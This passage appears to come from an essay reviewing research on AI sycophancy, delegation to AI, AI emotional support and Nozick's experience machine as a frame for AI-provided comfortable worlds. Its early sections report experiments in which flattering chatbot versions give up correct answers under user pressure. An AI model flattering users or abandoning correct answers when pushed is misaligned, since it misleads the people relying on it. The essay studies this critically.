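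Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, the "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were told to flatter mildly or strongly. All four did equally well on ordinary test questions, but the flattering versions gave in much more often when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer.

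Two hundred people then discussed social questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version each and rated it on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct answers after repeated pressure | Respect, compared with the objective version | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
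| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the objective version least, but they liked the extra-flattering version no more than the default. The default was already agreeable, matching the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time on tests where a neutral model would do so about half the time. People may stop noticing extra agreement beyond some level, or the ratings may mostly reflect a dislike of being contradicted. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so some people may have objected only to how the objective version disagreed.

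In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people used one of the versions to improve their own emails. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, flattering or not. However, the writing tasks were easy, and a language model graded the emails.

### Liking flattery without refusing the truth

A woman who pays to avoid a herpes test knows that she is avoiding information, but someone who returns to a flattering chatbot may simply think it gives good advice. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the flattering chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in Rathje and colleagues' experiments people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

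They could reach that view without wanting praise. Suppose a man is 80 per cent sure he was right in a quarrel. He thinks his adviser is equally likely to be a good judge, who is correct nine times in ten, or a poor one, who is correct six times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the adviser is good rises from 50 to 57 per cent if it agrees with him and falls to 37 per cent if it disagrees. He should therefore put more trust in an adviser that agrees with him, unless he knows it would have agreed with anybody.

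The same ignorance makes flattery pleasant. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she was right, and that believing she was right with probability p is worth 10p to her. An honest adviser who is correct 80 per cent of the time is equally likely to move her belief to 0.8 or 0.2, which is worth 5 on average. A flatterer approves of everyone who was right and 80 per cent of those who were wrong, so he has a 90 per cent chance of approving of her. If she mistakes him for the honest adviser, his approval raises her belief to 0.8 and his disapproval lowers it to 0.2, which is worth 7.4 on average. If she knew his approval rates, his approval would raise her belief only to about 0.56 and his disapproval would lower it to zero, which is again worth 5 on average.

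This woman gains 2.4 from flattery, but only because she mistakes it for an honest opinion. She might be quite willing to pay for the truth.

Some people do seem to know what they are choosing. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-way choice, people who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that their chatbot had given the most objective advice, so apparently not everyone who picked the flattering one was looking for objectivity. But people who want to feel understood aren't necessarily refusing the truth, since they can have a sympathetic conversation and still ask a blunt friend for advice later.

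Flattery may make that second conversation less likely. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with a flattering or a neutral chatbot and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had the flattering chatbot were more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough, and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. The effects were small. They resemble the behavior in Heese and Chen's experiment, where people stopped drawing balls once the news was good. Someone who stops discussing a problem in this way could keep a comfortable belief without ever deciding to protect it.

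None of these experiments measured how much people would pay for flattery. An experimenter could let people try a frank and a flattering assistant, then use the random-price mechanism to find out how much they would pay to keep one instead of the other. Some participants would also have to be told how often each assistant agrees with people who are wrong. Those who still paid for the flattering one would be knowingly paying for flattery. If most people switched to the frank one after learning this, the preference for flattery would largely come from misjudging which assistant is better.

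### Keeping the decision from people and machines alike

People often refuse to let an algorithm decide for them even when it would decide better, and the usual explanation is that they distrust machines. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) tested this explanation in two laboratory experiments with money at stake, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

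Suppose a participant would earn 10 by deciding for herself and 13 by delegating to either the AI or the person. If she distrusts machines and expects the AI to earn her only 9, she will delegate to the person but not to the AI. If she doesn't distrust machines but values deciding at 4, she will delegate to neither, because 10 + 4 is more than 13. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants behaved much more like the second case. Distrust of machines can't explain why they were reluctant to delegate to a person, let alone more reluctant than with the AI. A control premium, which people also pay when no machine is involved, can explain the reluctance but not why it was greater with a person.

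Overconfidence could also explain why people keep a decision rather than delegate it to an AI. A participant who learns that the AI outperforms most people may still think she is an exception, and so keep the decision because she expects to earn more. People can believe they are good at hiring or forecasting, unlike at choosing between two equally good gambles.

Participants' greater willingness to delegate to the AI needs a separate explanation. They may have thought the AI more accurate, or disliked having another person decide for them, as people apparently did in the earlier experiment with equally good gambles. Self-image may also matter, since admitting that a computer forecasts better is probably less humbling than admitting that another person does.

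People may care more about who decides when the decision is a moral one. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, note that earlier research found people were generally sceptical of AI in moral matters and tended to prefer that a human decide. Yet in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment on redistributing earnings, 64 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a person as the decision-maker, but they were happier with the decisions people made.

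This doesn't conflict with Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's result, because choosing between two outside decision-makers is different from giving up your own decision. A participant might want to decide for herself, prefer an algorithm if she can't, and still dislike what the algorithm does. In Schaap's experiment on delegating to AI, people's trade-offs between control and benefits also depended on context, so a general dislike of algorithms doesn't describe their choices well.

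### Support from an AI, wanted or not

The redistribution result shows that people can prefer one decision-maker and be happier with another. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar question in conversations about feelings. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or with another participant they didn't know. About two thirds chose the chatbot, mainly because they expected it to judge them less. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, told them which, and gave them five minutes to talk. The main analysis covers 944 people in two experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6.

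People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation well above every other group. For example, they rated the AI's empathy 0.72 points higher than people who had chosen the AI but got a stranger rated the stranger's. People who had chosen a human and got the AI mostly rated it about the same as others rated the strangers, although they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model scored the chatbots' replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the replies.

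Shi and colleagues randomised the partner but not whether people could choose, so their results don't show that choosing something makes it better or that people value the right to choose. People who choose a chatbot probably like chatbots more to begin with, and would have enjoyed one even without being given a choice. To separate the effect of choosing from that of existing preferences, researchers would have to ask people what they prefer, then give some of them the chatbot because they had asked for it and others the same chatbot by chance.

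After the conversation, Shi and colleagues asked participants whom they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1 per cent chose the AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. The difference appeared whether people had first chosen the AI or a human.

Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and found it less unpleasant than they had feared, although Shi and colleagues present it as a shift towards AI. Going by the group sizes they report, about 62 per cent of the people who would talk to a stranger had chosen the AI beforehand, and that share fell by some 17 points after the conversation. Among those who would talk to the AI, about 68 per cent had chosen it beforehand, and their overall preference barely changed. The people who talked to a stranger also rated strangers as much less judgemental afterwards.

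A 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI provides better evidence of a shift towards AI. They assigned people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. At the beginning and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could say yes to both.

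| Assigned subject | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human being, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The participants didn't choose their subject, and those who discussed impersonal matters hardly changed, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift. The figures cover only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and many of the others had missed daily conversations or surveys. People who disliked talking to a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out. Even after a month of personal conversations, many more people would choose a human than an AI.

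Flattery may have contributed to the preference for an AI. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to want an AI at the end, even after accounting for what they had wanted at the start. But people who confide more also give a chatbot more feelings to validate, so the validation may not have caused the preference.

These answers, too, only describe what people said they would do. Shi and colleagues did not track whom they actually turned to. If the shift is real, it also makes an AI's companionship harder to price, because someone who would pay nothing for it before using it might pay something a month later, even if she had never asked for it.

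## Would people choose a comfortable world provided by AI?

Someone who tires of a flattering chatbot can close it and call a friend. It is harder to predict what people would do if AI offered them a whole life of comfort, partly because such a life could be comfortable for different reasons.

In a false world, false beliefs make people happy. A man might believe that his AI companion loves him, or that millions of people admire a novel he never wrote. In a flattering world, AI never says anything false but dwells on what people like to hear, so a mediocre pianist often hears that her touch is good but doesn't hear that her timing is poor unless she asks. In an AI-run world, people know the truth and have everything they need, but AI makes the decisions, including what they eat and where they live.

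| World | What would attract people | What would put them off |
|---|---|---|
| False | Hope, freedom from dread, a good opinion of themselves | Curiosity, and any value they put on the truth itself |
| Flattering | A good opinion of themselves, and the pleasure of attending to good news | Curiosity about what the AI leaves out, and the need for frank advice |
| AI-run | Better outcomes, and relief from the effort and responsibility of choosing | The wish to decide for themselves |

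The flattering world need not involve sycophancy in the strict sense, because the facts support everything the pianist hears. She may still overrate her playing if she forgets that the AI selects those facts. People made a similar mistake when they drew too few unwelcome conclusions from vague but true messages about their intelligence.

### Two arguments

One could argue from the experiments that people would accept a comfortable world:

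1. People give up money to keep pleasant beliefs.
2. A comfortable world provided by AI would supply more pleasant beliefs than people have now.
3. What people pay for in small amounts, they would also choose for their whole lives.
4. Therefore, they would accept such a world.

An equally short argument leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. People give up money to make decisions themselves.
2. A comfortable world provided by AI would take decisions away from them.
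3. What people pay for in small amounts, they would also choose for their whole lives.
4. Therefore, they would refuse such a world.

These conclusions conflict only if they are about the same world. The false and flattering worlds supply pleasant beliefs, and a person could consistently accept either one but reject the AI-run world because it takes away their decisions. If one world did both, their choice would depend on whether they cared more about pleasant beliefs or about making their own decisions. None of the experiments described so far measured both motives in the same people.

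Each argument also relies on a claim that is true of only some people. More participants gave up $10 to be tested for herpes than gave it up to avoid the test, and some people would pay to have someone else choose between two equally good gambles. So the arguments show at most that some people would accept a comfortable world and others would refuse it.

The first argument has a further weakness when applied to the false world. A woman who refuses a herpes test knows that she doesn't know whether she has the virus. In the false world she would feel certain that she was healthy, whether or not she was. In experiments, people do come to hold false beliefs by forgetting bad results or misjudging evidence, but those experiments didn't offer them a false belief to buy.

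### From ten dollars to a whole life

Both arguments depend on the third premise, which has a little evidence behind it. In two of the experiments, the control premium rose roughly in proportion to the stakes. But the sums were still small, and applying the result to everything a person will ever have is a large extrapolation.

Even if the control premium stayed proportional to the stakes, however large they were, people might still accept an AI-run world. Suppose a woman's own decisions would give her a life worth 100, and she values making them at another 15. She would refuse an AI-run life worth 110 but accept one worth 120. The second argument therefore holds only if the premium is larger than the improvement AI could offer, and measuring the premium between two equally good gambles can't show that.

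The evidence on pleasant beliefs is harder to extend to a whole life, because a life contains many facts. Suppose one person in ten would pay to avoid each of ten unwelcome facts, and avoiding one makes a person no more or less likely to avoid another. About 65 per cent of people would then pay to avoid at least one of the ten, but only one in ten billion would pay to avoid them all. In reality some people are more inclined to avoid information than others, so the gap would be smaller. Still, the wish to avoid one or two facts may be very common even if few people want to be wrong about everything.

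AI could also reduce what people lose by staying ignorant, compared with the experiments. In the earlier example, a medical test is worth 14 to a woman. If knowing the result would distress her by 5, she takes the test today and is 9 better off. Now suppose an AI doctor could read the result and treat her if necessary without her noticing. She would gain the full 14 without the distress, so she would rather not know, unless she valued deciding about her own treatment at more than 5. Ignorance is much safer when someone else acts on the facts, so the false world would probably also have to be run by AI.

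The third premise also depends on people facing one large choice. They might instead enter a comfortable world through thousands of small ones, such as asking a chatbot before a friend or accepting recommendations because they are usually right. If so, experiments with small stakes may be a better guide than they seem, since each step would resemble the choices they measure. To learn how people would respond if offered such a world all at once, researchers have to rely on a hypothetical case.

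### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, unaware that they were in the machine, and think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years, they would come out briefly to choose their next two years of experiences from a large library. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need to stay outside to look after others.

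Nozick expected readers to refuse, and suggested three reasons: people want to do things, not just experience doing them; they want to be a certain sort of person; and they want contact with something deeper than a man-made reality. If so, hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it, must be false.

The experience machine creates a false world, but it also takes away decisions. In a later version (1989), Nozick added that a person inside would not seem to make any choices, and that part of what people want is actually to choose. People might therefore refuse the machine because they dislike false beliefs or because they want control. Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the real world any result its user could have produced. This is closer to an AI-run world, and he found it disturbing because such machines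 would live people's lives for them. But the surveys have concentrated on the experience machine.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of people refused the 1974 machine in a study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, and 71 per cent refused a shorter version in a study by Hindriks and Douven. Some refused for reasons that the story was supposed to exclude. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study seemed to reject part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, and 9 per cent of those who refused thought coming out every two years would be depressing.

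When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share who would accept rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A pill is more familiar than a tank, but its effect is also different. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who takes it still perceives the world correctly, and only her feelings no longer suit her situation. That makes the pill more like the flattering world than the false one. The higher rate gives some reason to think that people mind unwarranted good feelings less than being cut off from the facts.

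### Already inside

In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they had been in an experience machine all along. In the scenario, as quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), the operators admit that they connected the wrong person. The students can choose to return to their real lives, or to stay in the machine and forget the conversation.

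Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent preferred to stay in the machine if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent if they were really millionaires living in Monaco. In another version, students learned only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, and 59 per cent stayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that only 13 per cent chose reality in the reversed case, but that figure comes from the prison version, and most people would want to avoid prison whatever they thought of reality. Each version had only about 24 participants, so a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true share from about 30 to 70 per cent.

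De Brigard attributed these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. This would explain why people outside the machine refuse to enter it, while many who imagine already being inside choose to stay. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), Weijers defends this explanation with examples from everyday goods. When researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, only about 10 per cent swapped it for the other. In a survey of electricity customers, some had a reliable but expensive supply and others a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 per cent of each group preferred their own supply, and only 6 per cent wanted the other group's.

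But Rowland objects that De Brigard's scenario, like Nozick's, makes one option the status quo, in this case the machine. In a fair test, neither option would be the status quo. Weijers tried to provide one in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He asked students to advise Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. About 55 per cent said that the machine would be best for him.

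That is roughly 40 percentage points more than would plug in themselves in Nozick's version. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), the slides for a later talk, breaks the difference into steps. Removing distractions from Nozick's story accounts for 16 points, and asking about a stranger accounts for another 12. The last 12 come from Boris's divided past, which Weijers designed to neutralise the status quo. If he is right, status quo bias explains less than a third of the difference, although people may also care less about keeping a stranger's life as it is than about keeping their own.

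In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr notes that some people who refuse to enter the experience machine themselves would advise a stranger to enter it for good. Professional training doesn't seem to remove this kind of inconsistency. Löhr found that philosophers' answers to different versions of the thought experiment were only slightly more consistent than other people's.

In an earlier version of Weijers's Boris story, people in the machine made their own decisions, while in the later version it only felt as if they did. The share of students choosing the machine was 60 per cent in the earlier version and 55 per cent in the later one. The drop is consistent with a control premium, but it is small enough to be due to chance, and different students answered in different years. If people care greatly about making their own decisions, taking real decisions out of the machine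 should have put off more of them.

### Reality or other people?

The philosopher Basil Smith had another explanation for De Brigard's results. It may be quite reasonable to stay in the machine, because someone who leaves loses everyone she knows, or thinks she knows, and has to start again. Smith gave a more varied group of people from two countries a similar case that put more emphasis on starting again, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

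Weijers surveyed Americans online to test how much relationships affect this choice. In the first scenario, 42 per cent of 140 people thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine, where they would meet improved copies of the people they liked. In the second, all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of a different group of 101 people thought they should accept. People in the second scenario could not get their real friends back, so they were choosing between simulated friends and life without their old friends.

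In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers concludes that people care less about living in reality than about continuing their relationships. Many survey respondents said they would give up reality to avoid loneliness. But a lonely reality is also much less pleasant, so the survey doesn't show how much they valued relationships apart from pleasure. Other people's choices may also have made the experience machine seem safer or more normal.

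Whatever the reason for it, the 26-point difference matters for whether people would choose a comfortable world provided by AI, because each person who enters makes life outside a little lonelier for those who know her. Most people could refuse at first and still end up entering, even though they would all have preferred that nobody did.

In the first group, people who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the machine, as were people with more interest in virtual reality. Weijers had tested many such characteristics and had not yet corrected for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

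Life in the machine was much more enjoyable in Weijers's Boris story, so Rowland thought that people who valued reality might still choose the machine because they valued the extra pleasure more. Rowland therefore told 81 people that Boris would be exactly as happy either way, and 73 recommended reality. Of the other eight, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

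The survey had no option for rating the two lives equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious mistake. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The more important limitation is that Boris gave up nothing for reality. *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) calls such an advantage a "freebie" and argues that it distorts people's judgement. Someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters would still choose reality in case she is wrong. Rowland's survey therefore suggests that most people would pay something for reality, but it doesn't show how much.

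De Brigard (2025) keeps his earlier view in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. He adds aversion to risk as a reason people refuse the machine, and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people find meaning in simulated experiences. People who use these worlds are making a real choice, not answering a survey. But users of Second Life know that it is a simulation, can log off and can meet other people there, so they have not chosen a false world.

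Smith's broadest objection is that a survey can't put respondents in the state of mind of someone who really faces such a decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that calm respondents may judge more rationally than frightened ones, and that philosophers want to know which life is better, not what people would do under pressure. That is a fair defense of using the surveys to assess hedonism, but it doesn't help predict whether people would choose a comfortable world, because those choosing might well be frightened, lonely or tired. People are also more willing to take a genetic test when the offer is hypothetical than when it is real, so survey answers about a whole life deserve at least as much caution.

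### AI that steers choices

An AI-run world could still let people make their own decisions. In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein (2025) discusses "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose products or courses of action. He argues that they could make people much better off by supplying missing information and correcting biases, while leaving them free to choose something else. For example, a car buyer who looks only at the price may forget how much she will spend on fuel. A choice engine could point out this cost to her future self, which economists call an internality, before she buys.

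Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants them to keep a high degree of freedom, even when their choices harm their future selves. He also thinks legal safeguards are necessary, because the engines may have their own biases, including some nobody can anticipate, and self-interested companies or officials may use the engines to exploit people.

If Sunstein is right, the second premise of the second argument is false, because people could have the benefits of an AI-run world and still keep the right to decide. Participants paid for that right in most of the experiments on control, whereas here people would keep it without paying.

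Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay by Brendan McCord on a later paper by Sunstein, replies that a right to opt out is not enough. McCord relies on John Stuart Mill's claim that people develop judgement by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who accepts an engine's advice on one car loses little. But if she does the same with every important choice for ten years, she may no longer be able to tell when to overrule it. A better engine makes it more sensible to defer, so she gets less practice at choosing.

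McCord also asks who decides what counts as a bias. An engine is supposed to recommend what a person would choose if she were well informed and thinking clearly. But if she often eats late at night, somebody has to judge whether this is weakness or something she enjoys. When the engine makes that judgement, it helps to determine what she wants, and later treats her altered wants as her own. McCord thinks the person would experience this change as self-improvement.

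The evidence for the first of these worries is still indirect. McCord cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school students who practised with ChatGPT did 48 per cent better on the practice work but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without it. This shows that people can do better with help while learning less, but solving set exercises is different from working out what one wants. A person who no longer has to compare insurance policies might spend the time on decisions she finds more important, and get plenty of practice from those.

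McCord's objection is still a problem for the view that the control premium will protect people. In the experiments, people saw what they would lose before they decided whether to pay, but someone using a choice engine loses a little practice each time without warning. People who dislike the effort of choosing could keep the right to decide all their lives and hardly ever use it. To see whether their judgement suffers, researchers could give a choice engine to a random half of a group for a year, then take it away and compare how well the two halves choose.

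### Why a price does not settle what is good

If researchers knew exactly what everyone would pay to enter or avoid each of these worlds, they would know what people want, but not yet which world would be good for them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that most people can prefer reality to Nozick's experience machine without reality being good for everyone. Similarly, most people value wealth, but someone who is indifferent to it isn't necessarily making a mistake. A more cautious argument is that the best explanation of why so many people value reality is that it is valuable. How convincing that is depends on the other explanations, and status quo bias, attachment to family and distrust of machines could each account for part of the preference.

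What people will pay also depends on things other than their own good. A mother might pay a great deal to stay out of the machine because her children need her. That would show how much she cares about them, but life in the machine could still be better for her. Mistaken beliefs also affect what people will pay. A man may pay for a flattering adviser because he thinks it is honest, or refuse the machine because he wrongly believes it will break down.

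The same person may even value the same life differently depending on whether she is already living it. Suppose a woman outside the machine would pay $1,000 to stay out, but would also pay $1,000 to stay in if she learned that she had always been inside. De Brigard's results suggest that some people have preferences like these. Her first payment would imply that the machine is worse than reality, and her second that it is better. A third payment could not show which is right, because she would still have to make it from inside or outside the machine.

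Judging what is good for people from the prices they would pay requires a theory of well-being, and the conclusion depends on which theory one uses. According to hedonism, anyone who pays to avoid a lifetime of bliss makes themselves worse off. If a good life means getting what one wants, the machine would be bad for most of Weijers's students and good for the 16 per cent who would plug in. Nozick thought that contact with reality matters whether or not a person wants it, so a lifetime in the machine would be a loss even for someone who had gladly paid to enter.
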